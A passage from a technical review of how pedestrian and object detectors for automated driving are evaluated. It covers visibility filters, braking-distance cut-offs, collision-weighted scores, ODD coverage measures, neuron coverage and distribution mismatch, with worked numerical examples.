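The reasonable subset filters people by size and visibility, so one would expect it to leave out those who are far away or behind something. Feifel and colleagues found that it also leaves out some who stand in plain view just in front of the car. They attribute this to the sparse labels, which consist of a box around the whole person and another around the visible part.

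The way CityPersons calculates visibility suggests one explanation. The box around the whole person always has a width of 0.41 times its height, however slim the person is. The box around the visible part fits tightly. Visibility is the area of the tight box divided by that of the standard one, so for someone in full view

visibility = width of the person / (0.41 × height of the person)

A person 1.7 metres tall who stands sideways to the camera might be 30 centimetres wide. The formula gives 0.30 / 0.70 = 43 per cent, which is below the required 65 per cent, so the scoring program would drop this person as heavily hidden.

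Feifel and colleagues replace the two boxes with outlines. CityPersons uses pictures from an older dataset, Cityscapes, whose annotators had marked which object each pixel belongs to, so a program can check what else is inside a person's box. A person counts as hidden by the environment if the box contains a good deal of car, tree or traffic sign, and as hidden by a crowd if it contains other people. Some cases are ambiguous because both apply. The remaining people are clearly visible, and the method divides them by height into foreground and background. The validation images contain 348 people in the foreground, 1,269 in the background, 364 hidden by the environment, 438 hidden by a crowd and 130 ambiguous cases. Feifel and colleagues used trial and error to set the limits that separate hidden from visible people.

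They also sort false alarms by type, since a second box around a real pedestrian disrupts driving less than a pedestrian reported on an empty road. A box with the right centre but the wrong size is a scale error. A box that overlaps a real person with an IoU of at least 0.25, but fits too poorly to count as a hit, is a localisation error. Any other false alarm is a "ghost detection".

Feifel and colleagues then trained four detector designs 11 times each. The table shows the mean log-average miss rates in per cent. For the last column, they counted only ghost detections as false alarms.

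| Design | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The designs rank in the same order on the reasonable subset as on the background, which suggests that distant people dominate the reasonable subset. By the last column, the designs ranked second and last on the reasonable subset have swapped places. BGC-HRNet-w32 ranks first in every column, but its 95 per cent confidence interval in the last column (1.2 to 2.0) overlaps that of FPN-ResNet-50 (1.2 to 2.5).

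All four designs miss far fewer people in the foreground than in the reasonable subset as a whole, so the usual score overstates how often they miss nearby pedestrians. The score is misleading mainly because it improves when a detector finds more distant people, which may lead a developer to pick the wrong detector.

Feifel and colleagues also lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01 to see whether the detectors could find everyone in the foreground. Of the 44 trained detectors, 37 found all 348 people, and the other seven each missed one. But even the detector with the fewest false alarms produced 0.48 per image. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that is about five false alarms a second, unless later stages of the software remove them.

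By the rule for tests without failures, finding 348 out of 348 shows only that the miss rate is below about 0.9 per cent, and only if the cases are independent. The validation set consists of 500 images from three cities. Feifel and colleagues also used it to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold, so the miss rate would probably be higher on new streets.

### A cut-off from the braking distance

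The line between foreground and background comes from a calculation of how far ahead a car must see a person in order to stop. Feifel and colleagues add four distances:

distance = margin + rear axle to front of car + v² / (2 × μ × g) + v × reaction time

The calculation uses an assumed speed v of 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second), a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 (a slippery road) and a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, with gravitational acceleration g equal to 9.81 m/s². The margin is 2 metres, and the rear axle is 4 metres behind the front of the car. The car travels 11.8 metres while braking and 3.3 metres during the reaction time, rounded up to 12 and 4. The total is 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in a Cityscapes picture.

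This calculation is a better reason for a limit than habit, because anyone can check and change its assumptions. The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a child one metre tall, assuming that height in pixels is inversely proportional to distance.

| Speed | Distance needed | Height of a 1.7 m adult | Height of a 1 m child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 22 m | 190 pixels | 112 pixels |
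| 50 km/h | 45 m | 93 pixels | 55 pixels |
| 70 km/h | 79 m | 53 pixels | 31 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 150 m | 28 pixels | 16 pixels |

The limit of 190 pixels is right only for adults at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, an adult half that height in the image is already close enough to matter. A one-metre child standing 22 metres away is 112 pixels tall, so the method treats the child as background until the car is within about 13 metres. Feifel and colleagues expect measured distances to separate foreground from background better than pixel height does, and the error with the child is a strong reason to use them.

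Based on the same numbers, with this camera on a slippery road, the old 50-pixel limit includes every relevant adult at speeds up to about 70 km/h but starts to exclude relevant small children just above 50 km/h. On a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the distance needed at 30 km/h falls from 22 to 15 metres, so the limits could be less strict.

The camera also affects which people a minimum pixel height excludes. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, present a set of paired thermal and ordinary pictures from the area around Grenoble. They take 50 metres as the distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a person, assuming a good road surface and almost no reaction time. At that distance, an adult is about 29 pixels tall on one of their two thermal cameras and 41 on the other, and would be roughly 84 in a Cityscapes picture. A 50-pixel minimum would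 therefore exclude this person from both thermal cameras' pictures but not from a Cityscapes picture. More than 35 per cent of the people labelled in the thermal test images are 29 pixels tall or smaller. If the ODD includes fast roads, the dataset needs labels for people of that size, and the score has to include them.

### Weighting objects by collision risk

Distance alone does not indicate how a person or object is moving. A person 20 metres away who is stepping into the road matters more than one at the same distance who is walking away from it. Several groups have therefore proposed scores that depend on whether the car and the object could collide.

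In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, text from 2020), Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues predict the positions of the car and every other road user over slightly more than the car's braking time. If an undetected object comes closer than a safe distance in that period, they reduce the score according to the estimated severity of the collision. In one example, they took a street scene from KITTI and raised the speeds so that a collision would follow. A detector finds five of the nine objects with no false alarms, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall 56 per cent. But its safety score is zero because one of the objects it misses is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill.

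Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, describe a simulated accident in which a car approaches from the left and the detector never finds it. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects. The safety score for objects falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the 28th as the cars converge. The sensors were statistical models, so the example shows how the score behaves but not how well any real detector performs.

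Both scores include the severity of a collision, and estimating it requires information that street datasets rarely contain. For example, the formula for pedestrian deaths in *EPSM* uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. For an impact at 50 km/h, it gives a probability of death of about 3 per cent for a 30-year-old and 29 per cent for an 80-year-old, so the estimated severity depends heavily on any age the tester has to assume.

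Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, leave severity out and give each object a weight between 0 and 1, which they call its criticality. They assume that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. From this they calculate the current distance d, the distance r at their closest approach and the time t until then. Each value produces a partial weight that falls from 1 to 0 as the value approaches a limit set by the tester. For distance, with a limit D, the partial weight is

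κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D)²)

The weights κ_r and κ_t follow the same formula with limits R and T. The total weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) × (1 − κ_r) × (1 − κ_t)

With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 15 metres away has a distance weight of 0.75. If it is driving away, the other two weights are 0 and the total is also 0.75. If it will pass within 10 metres in 4 seconds, all three weights are 0.75 and the total is 0.98. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), a later paper on this model, describes the total as a linear combination of the three weights. If the three weights counted equally, the departing car's total would be only 0.25, so testers need to state which formula they used.

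The weights then replace the simple counts in recall:

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ of the objects found / (Σ κ of the objects found + Σ κ of the objects missed)

Here κ is the weight calculated from an object's true position and speed, and κ′ is the weight calculated from the detector's estimates. Weighted recall divides the sum of κ′ over the detected objects by the sum of κ over all objects, so it can be perfect even when the detector misses a car. Suppose a detector finds a car with a true weight of 0.6, overestimates its weight as 0.9, and misses another car with a weight of 0.3. The weighted recall is 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 1. Using true weights in the numerator as well would give 0.67.

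Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in the nuScenes validation set, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. They ranked the detectors by ordinary average precision and by a weighted version. The two rankings differed for 567 of the combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the car's true centre to count as a hit, and for 1,425 when it could lie up to 4 metres away.

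Many of these changes in rank are between detectors with nearly equal scores. In one of the settings with the largest changes, the detector with the best ordinary score leads its nearest rival by 0.722 to 0.717, but trails it by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted score. The validation set contains only 150 scenes, so a difference of less than a thousandth could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the choice of score can change which of two similar detectors ranks higher, but it is much weaker evidence that the higher-ranked one is safer.

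### Errors as lost speed and required braking

A weight of 0.9 has no unit, and it does not tell an engineer what the car would have had to do. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, translate each error into a manoeuvre. For a missed object they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid hitting it. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

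a = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle that its detector initially missed. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car must brake at 3.8 m/s² if it detects the vehicle from 30 metres away, and at 9.1 m/s² from 15 metres. Kaul and colleagues use the highest braking rate required while the object goes undetected. They class a miss as critical from 4 m/s² and as an emergency above 6 m/s², and cap the result at 10 m/s², near the physical limit. A separate measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

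The effect of a phantom object can be measured by multiplying the average braking demand by the time the phantom lasts. One phantom appeared about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, but the total came to 7.2 metres per second (26 km/h) of needless speed loss. A frame-by-frame measure would have rated it as minor.

The unit can mislead, however. The worst phantom of this kind on nuScenes has a speed loss of 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which is more than any car could lose. The recorded car did not react to the phantom and kept driving, so the calculation counts new braking in every frame. The measure can rank phantoms by how disruptive they might be, but it does not predict how much a car would slow down.

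Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three detection systems. On nuScenes cars, CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but they caused a third less total speed loss, because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and each caused a larger loss on average. BEVFusion had only 3,440 phantoms, but it missed more cars than the other two and its misses required the most braking in total, a trade-off that a single number would hide. The ranking of AB3DMOT and CenterPoint reversed on a second dataset, Argoverse 2. All three systems also ran at the same confidence threshold, which suits some detectors better than others.

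### When the risk rule hides a failure

A weight of zero excludes an object from the test, just as the old filter excludes pedestrians below 50 pixels. Whether a collision-based score is safer than that filter depends on how often its rule gives a low weight to something dangerous.

The assumption that everyone keeps their present speed can give a weight of 0 to a car that matters. Suppose the limits are again 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h is following another 35 metres ahead. If the leading car is half a metre per second slower, the two are on a collision course and the leading car's weight is 1. If it is half a metre per second faster, all three partial weights are 0 and a detector can miss it without penalty. But the leading car may brake a moment later, and the follower covers 35 metres in 1.3 seconds.

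Pedestrians change direction more easily than cars. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for identifying critical pedestrians in simulated accidents. Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, identified only 3 per cent of the pedestrians labelled as critical, but 99 per cent of its warnings were correct. A rule based on the time left for an evasive manoeuvre identified 97 per cent, but nine out of ten of its warnings were wrong. The researchers' own rule, which allows for pedestrians who turn suddenly, identified 45 per cent, and 96 per cent of its warnings were correct.

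There is no standard definition of a critical object, so these labels also come from rules. One labelling method draws a circle around each pedestrian that covers everywhere they could walk, so a rule that assumes a straight path will inevitably produce different labels. The figures therefore measure agreement between rules, not how many people would have been hit. The choice of rule still matters a great deal, because a test restricted to pedestrians with a short time to collision would have left out nearly all the people who are relevant under a more cautious rule.

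A rule can also be too broad. Kaul and colleagues score an object only if it could collide with the car within five seconds. When they allowed the car and the object to accelerate, brake and swerve within moderate limits, 98 per cent of the missed objects passed this check. When they assumed a single predicted path for each, 2 per cent passed, and the number of misses rated critical or worse fell from 2,946 to 47. Under the broad check, about 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to the side. The check does not account for lanes, so it treats oncoming traffic on the other side of the road as a threat. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, but say the scores are not suitable for safety certification.

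In one simulation by Volk and colleagues, a detector with low recall still scored well for safety. On a country road with only two other objects, the detector YOLOv3 had a recall of 60 per cent and a safety score of 0.78, while another, RRC, had a recall of 14 per cent and a score of 0.79, which they class as "very good". They explain that one object was too far away to matter. That may justify the score for this drive, but a recall of 14 per cent would worry anyone planning to use the detector on a faster road.

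Testers can also raise a score by choosing favourable limits. Ceccarelli and Montecchi obtained the highest weighted scores for two detectors with limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, which leave few cars that matter. They warn that such settings may not be practical and say that the intended use should determine the limits. A developer who picked these limits after seeing the results would be repeating the old filter's mistake, even if the reasons sounded better.

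Whether a person or object is relevant also depends on the car's plans. A cyclist riding beside the car at the same speed has no finite time to collision, yet is in danger if the car turns right. The speeds and routes in a dataset come from the vehicle that recorded it, and a different driving program might go faster, turn elsewhere or leave less room. How well the program copes with perception errors also matters. On nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if the detector places it more than 2 metres from its true centre, but note that a real planner might handle an error of 2.1 metres without trouble.

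These problems are a reason for labelling everyone and deciding afterwards who counts. If each record also contains the distance, speed and direction of every object, testers can recalculate the score for a higher speed, a wetter road or a pedestrian who turns around. CityPersons has only still images with boxes and outlines, so testers cannot calculate time to collision from its labels. Collision-based scores require richer records, such as those in nuScenes, which would also let testers select whole frames by risk.

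## Covering the combinations of conditions

Choosing frames by risk cannot reveal a condition that nobody recorded. If a fleet never drove in snow at night, its data contain no such frames. To find these gaps, testers need a list of the conditions that should be in the dataset, but the full list is usually too long to work through.

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and road type, and each can take four values. They combine in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and every further attribute multiplies that number. But there are only 720 pairs of values, because there are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values for each choice. Each image contains 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can contain all 720. There are 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations of three values, which is still manageable.

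### How to calculate coverage

Software engineers have long measured tests this way and call the result combinatorial coverage. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted it to datasets for automated driving under the name k-projection coverage, where k is the number of attributes considered together:

k-projection coverage = Σ min(cases found, cases required) / Σ cases required

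Both sums run over every possible combination of values of k attributes. If each combination requires one case, the result is the share of combinations that appear in the dataset. Experts can give important values a higher weight, and the product of the weights in a combination is the number of cases it requires. If rain has a weight of 2 and darkness a weight of 3, the dataset needs six cases of rain in the dark. Cases beyond the required number do not count, so extra sunny images cannot make up for a missing foggy one.

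A small example has three attributes with two values each, and three images.

| Image | Time | Weather | Glare from a low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | yes |
| 2 | day | rain | no |
| 3 | night | clear | no |

Of the 12 pairs of values, only 11 are possible, because the sun cannot cause glare at night. The images contain nine of the 11, so coverage is 82 per cent. Rain at night and rain with glare are missing. If a tester counted the impossible pair, coverage would be 75 per cent and could never reach 100.

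Adding two images, one of rain at night and one of daytime rain with glare, brings coverage of pairs to 100 per cent. The dataset still has no image of a clear day without glare, which is probably the most common condition. Full coverage of pairs doesn't require one, because each of the three pairs in that combination already appears in another image.

Some pairs of conditions are impossible even though no single rule excludes them. For example, if trees have leaves only in summer and snow falls only in winter, then leaves and snow cannot occur together. A program therefore has to check whether each pair can occur in at least one complete scene that follows all the rules.

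Cheng and colleagues tried their method on six attributes: weather, curve of the lane, number of lanes, current lane, a car ahead and an oncoming car. The values of these attributes form 96 full combinations, but only 72 are possible because a car cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road. The same rule excludes one of the 70 pairs of values, leaving 69. Starting from five existing images, the program repeatedly chose the new scene that would cover the most missing pairs and had a driving simulator render it. Six new images completed the coverage of pairs, but the 11 images together cover at most 15 per cent of the 72 full combinations.

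The coverage figure also depends on what is counted. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give an example with four tests of four yes-or-no settings. Two of the six pairs of settings appear with all four of their value combinations, so 33 per cent of pairs are fully covered. The same tests cover 19 of the 24 value combinations, or 79 per cent.

### Why pairs are weaker evidence for a neural network

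Testing pairs of conditions makes sense if most failures depend on only a few conditions. The US standards institute NIST makes that assumption in its *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Tool User Guide* (2012), based on records of software failures. For example, a program may crash only when a particular printer is used with a particular paper size. Any test that combines the two will expose the fault, whatever the other settings.

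Neural networks differ from conventional software in two ways. First, a network may cope with any two of rain, darkness and a dirty lens but fail when all three together leave too little contrast. *TestifAI* (2026), which proposes a testing method for neural networks, notes that existing combinatorial methods aim for diverse tests but do not predict how the network will respond to larger combinations. Second, one printer and one paper size fully specify a test setting, but "rain at night" describes countless different images, and a network that passes on one may fail on another.

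Coverage can still help to choose test cases. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used it to select sets of handwritten-digit images that were harder for a model. This supports using coverage to look for weaknesses, which is a less demanding use than showing that none remain. In EASA's guidance, covering all pairs of ODD parameters is likewise one of several checks on a trained model.

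### From 55 million conditions to 76,416

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, requiring a case for every full combination that remains after removing the irrelevant ones. Its example is VerticalCAS, a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test for this approach because a few numbers describe the whole situation.

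The first step of the method is to group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become a single parameter. VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so Stefani and colleagues skipped this step. They looked for dependencies between parameters and turned these into rules that remove combinations. They then divided each parameter into bins and counted the bins that contained data.

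| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 kinds | 9 | 1 |

The first column of bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two of the parameters to a single bin each leaves 192,000, which is 99.7 per cent fewer.

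Two rules then reduce the 192,000 further. The first removes intruders too far above or below to be reached in time. Stefani and colleagues count a vertical distance of up to 100 feet as a near collision, and the aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With t seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is therefore

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t) feet

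At ten seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds onwards the whole range matters. The second rule removes encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the rules leave 76,416 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues compared these with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that the rules keep (2.62 per cent). Low figures were to be expected because they had not designed the simulations for coverage. More than two-thirds of the filled combinations were ones that the rules remove. The program also lists every empty combination. This list is more useful to a developer than the percentage, because engineers can turn it into new simulations until no combination is empty.

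### Which reductions are justified

The rule about reachable altitudes is well founded as long as the intruder flies level. It follows from how fast the aircraft can move, so anyone can check it.

The rule about aircraft moving apart is harder to defend than the reachability rule, and it removes half of the grid, compared with about a fifth. It assumes that the aircraft will keep moving in their present directions, whereas the reachability rule allows for an aircraft that suddenly climbs or descends as fast as it can. Suppose the intruder is 200 feet above and ten seconds away, and the pilot is descending. The rule removes this case as non-critical, so the test cannot catch the error if the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft could gain up to 250 feet in those ten seconds and end up within 100 feet of the intruder.

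Most of the reduction comes from the two parameters with a single bin. Stefani and colleagues fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruders in their simulations fly level. They dropped the previous advice because it keeps successive instructions consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. These choices suit a demonstration, but in a safety case they would exclude every climbing or descending intruder and any check on whether the network contradicts its own advice. The same simulations would cover at most about 0.1 per cent of the original 55,296,000 combinations.

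For dependencies known only from data, the method also lets developers drop combinations with negligible probability if the authority agrees. This would exclude cases because they are rare, so the decision should also depend on how severe a failure would be.

### One parameter at a time

A second paper by Stefani's group, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), adds a check on each individual parameter. Every bin of the parameter must contain at least one data point, and the values must then occur in roughly the intended proportions. The number of bins must be fixed beforehand so that nobody can widen them to eliminate empty ones.

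The simulations filled all the bins for time to closest approach, 90 per cent of those for relative altitude and 64 per cent of those for the aircraft's own vertical rate. These figures are much higher than 2.62 per cent, even though the paper uses somewhat wider altitude limits and finer bins for the vertical rate. A dataset can include every altitude and every climb rate but still lack most combinations of them.

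Relative altitude also failed one of the two checks on proportions. Its data covered nearly the whole range, from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above, but most of the values lay within 500 feet. The target was an assumed bell curve, and according to the paper, real encounters may well cluster at small altitude differences, so the failure may partly reflect a poor target.

The paper puts the check on proportions before the check on combinations because adding data to correct the proportions would change which combinations are present. But filling tens of thousands of empty combinations with one simulation each would distort the proportions again, so developers might have to repeat both steps several times or keep two separate datasets.

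Some published coverage scores do not count bins. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates programs that generate driving scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score". Reviewers give each program a mark from 0.10 to 1.00 for each of six features, such as road types and pedestrians and cyclists, and the score is the average mark times 100. A program with the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists and full marks for everything else would score 85.

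### Cubes on a railway track

Another way to keep the number of combinations small is to start with a tiny domain. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) divide an ODD into "micro-ODDs", each simple enough to test thoroughly, and plan to join them. The first micro-ODD covers a shunting locomotive that drives from one particular track to another in a Munich freight yard, in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

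No list of the obstacles that could lie on the track, such as animals, people and lost cargo, would be complete. Schäfer and Cichon therefore replace all obstacles with plain cubes. They argue that the locomotive has to stop for whatever is in its way, so it only needs to detect that something is there. The cubes' edges range from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must detect, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon.

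They divided the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout changed, and derived eight variations, some with obstacles and some without. They simulated each variation with seven cube sizes, including zero for no cube, for a total of 56 runs. The main outcome was whether the locomotive crashed or stopped safely. This measures the whole chain from sensor to brakes and needs no rule about how well a predicted box must fit.

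The runs exposed several faults. When a cube stood on the locomotive's own track, the software reliably detected cubes up to 1.5 metres, became unreliable at 2 metres and missed those of 2.5 and 3 metres. A tester who assumed that large objects are easier to detect, and so tried only the smallest, would not have found this fault. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track. Its digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so it showed the track slightly out of place on curves.

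An outcome measure that counts only crashes as failures would miss the needless stops and give a perfect score to a locomotive that never moves. Schäfer and Cichon avoided this by also requiring the locomotive to drive on when its own track was clear.

It is less certain that cubes can stand in for real obstacles. The software under test detects obstacles by grouping nearby laser points, without a learned classifier, so a cube is a reasonable substitute for a crate. But a neural network trained on camera images responds to colour, texture and outline, so it might detect every cube and miss a person lying across the rails, or the reverse. Cubes would be a valid test of such a network only if experiments had first shown that its results on cubes predict its results on people.

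The mosaic also leads to too many combinations to test, which is the problem it was meant to avoid. Repeating the 56 runs for four kinds of weather, three levels of light and ten routes would take 6,720 runs. Failures that depend on moving from one piece to the next, such as driving out of a dark shed into sunlight, would need separate tests.

### What a filled bin proves

Every method described so far depends on where the bin boundaries are set. If Schäfer and Cichon had put all cubes from 0.5 to 3 metres into one bin, a single 1-metre cube would have filled it, and the failures at 2.5 metres would have gone undetected. Wider bins can also raise the coverage score without any new simulation. Doubling the width of every bin in the VerticalCAS grid would reduce its 192,000 combinations to 24,000, and coverage could rise from 3.4 per cent to as much as 27 per cent, depending on how closely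 the filled combinations cluster.

Most very narrow bins would stay empty however much data testers collected. Testers should instead place boundaries where the system's behaviour changes. If errors become much more common below a certain light level, that level should be a boundary, and the bins on either side can be narrower. Testers rarely know these levels at the start, so they should expect to redraw the boundaries after the first results. They should then keep the old score on record and collect new cases for the final test.

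A filled bin also gives almost no information about the failure rate inside it. Under the rule for tests without failures, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent separately in each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS combinations would take 299 successes in each, or almost 23 million cases. A coverage score does not depend on the system's answers, so a network that got every case wrong would have the same coverage as a perfect one. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

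Finally, checking coverage can reveal gaps only in the attributes listed. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare datasets built from such lists with quota sampling, in which an interviewer must find, say, 50 men and 50 women but may pick whoever is convenient. The quotas guarantee the right number of each sex and nothing else. In one example they cite, a sample of Italian towns chosen to match the country on some variables represented it poorly on the others. They argue that however many factors a dataset's makers control, it will still differ from a random sample in the rest.

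Goldman and Tsotsos conclude from this that there is little statistical foundation for evaluating models on held-out test images. That goes too far, since they also describe something close to a random sample, namely all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year, if the images change little from year to year. Testers can approximate this by filling each bin with cases drawn at random from many different recordings, in line with the advice of Abrecht and colleagues to record in many real situations. If all the night images come from one street, the dataset nominally covers "night", but testers learn only how the system performs on that street.

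Experts therefore still have to judge whether the list is good enough. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, describes trials on aviation data of many methods for assessing completeness. None isolated even part of what makes a dataset complete, and all gave "fuzzy" information that needed careful expert analysis.

### Looking inside the network

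Neuron coverage was an attempt to do without a list of attributes. Programmers often measure how many lines of their code a set of tests has run, because a line that never ran could contain an undiscovered fault. For a neural network this is nearly useless, since almost any image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons, the small units whose outputs make up the network's calculation. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test case:

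neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

Researchers hoped that an unusual condition would activate neurons that ordinary cases leave idle, even if nobody had thought to list that condition. But the share of neurons activated depends heavily on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and so the same range of handwriting, activated 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network, 76.4 per cent in another and 83.6 per cent in a third.

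A high neuron coverage score does not mean that the test set covers the operating domain. A network trained only on clear days may have no neuron that responds specifically to fog. Clear-day images could then activate every neuron, giving a score of 100 per cent with no foggy images in the test set. The measure is least informative about conditions missing from the training data, where testers most need help.

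Experiments have also given little support to the idea that activating more neurons finds more faults. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) retrained image classifiers on altered images that raised coverage and on others that did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. That experiment concerns training more than testing, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined test sets directly, using language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly detected that an input was new. Coverage did reflect how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations.

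More elaborate versions have other problems. Some count combinations of neurons, which according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) can take a great deal of computation for large networks. A layer of 1,000 neurons, each either on or off, has about two million pairs of states. Another version, NLC, measures how strongly the outputs of neurons vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC is not a coverage measure. Its value has no upper limit, so no result could indicate complete coverage, and a tester who obtained a higher value would still not know which conditions were missing.

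## Matching the frequencies met in operation

A dataset can cover every listed condition and still give the wrong failure rate, because coverage doesn't measure how often each condition occurs. For example, if a tester of a shuttle's pedestrian detector collects the same number of examples for each of four conditions, the overall failure rate weights the conditions equally, even if the shuttle encounters pedestrians in some of them more often than in others.

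| Condition | Share of pedestrians in operation | Share in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 25% | 1% |
| Clear night | 20% | 25% | 3% |
| Rain | 7% | 25% | 4% |
| Fog | 3% | 25% | 20% |

Coverage is 100 per cent. The test gives a miss rate of (1 + 3 + 4 + 20) / 4 = 7.0 per cent, but in operation the detector misses 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.07 × 4 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.18 per cent of pedestrians.

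A test set can be called representative only after someone has stated which frequencies it should match. Under EASA's guidance, as Stefani and colleagues summarise it, data should follow the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs. The developer prescribes that distribution. If this developer had prescribed 25 per cent for each condition, the test set would count as representative, but its 7.0 per cent figure would still not apply to any real shuttle. The prescribed frequencies therefore need a documented source outside the dataset.

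### The distance between two mixes

The simplest measure of a mismatch is the total variation distance (TVD). If pᵢ is the share of condition i in operation and qᵢ its share in the test, then

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In the example, the TVD is ½ × (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.22) = 0.45. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no condition in common. It equals the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any group of conditions, here the 45-point difference in the share of clear days. If each condition has the same miss rate in the test as in operation, the overall miss rate in the test differs from the one in operation by at most the TVD times the gap between the highest and lowest miss rates for individual conditions, here 0.45 × 19 = 8.6 points.

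A second family of measures uses ratios instead of differences. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It becomes infinite if the test lacks a condition that occurs in operation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing both mixes with their average m:

JSD = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m)

With natural logarithms it runs from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69. The four-condition example gives 0.13.

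Neither TVD nor JSD rises much when a rare condition is missing. If the tester matched the other three conditions and left out fog, the TVD would be 0.03 and the JSD 0.01. Both values look excellent, but the measured miss rate would fall to 1.63 per cent and nobody would have tested the detector in fog.

Stefani and colleagues use the KL divergence itself and replace the share of an empty bin with one in a million to keep the result finite. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a fail. The test without fog would score 0.28, which they would class as moderate. However, this score depends on the replacement value, and using one in a billion would raise it to 0.49. Their separate check for empty bins is more dependable.

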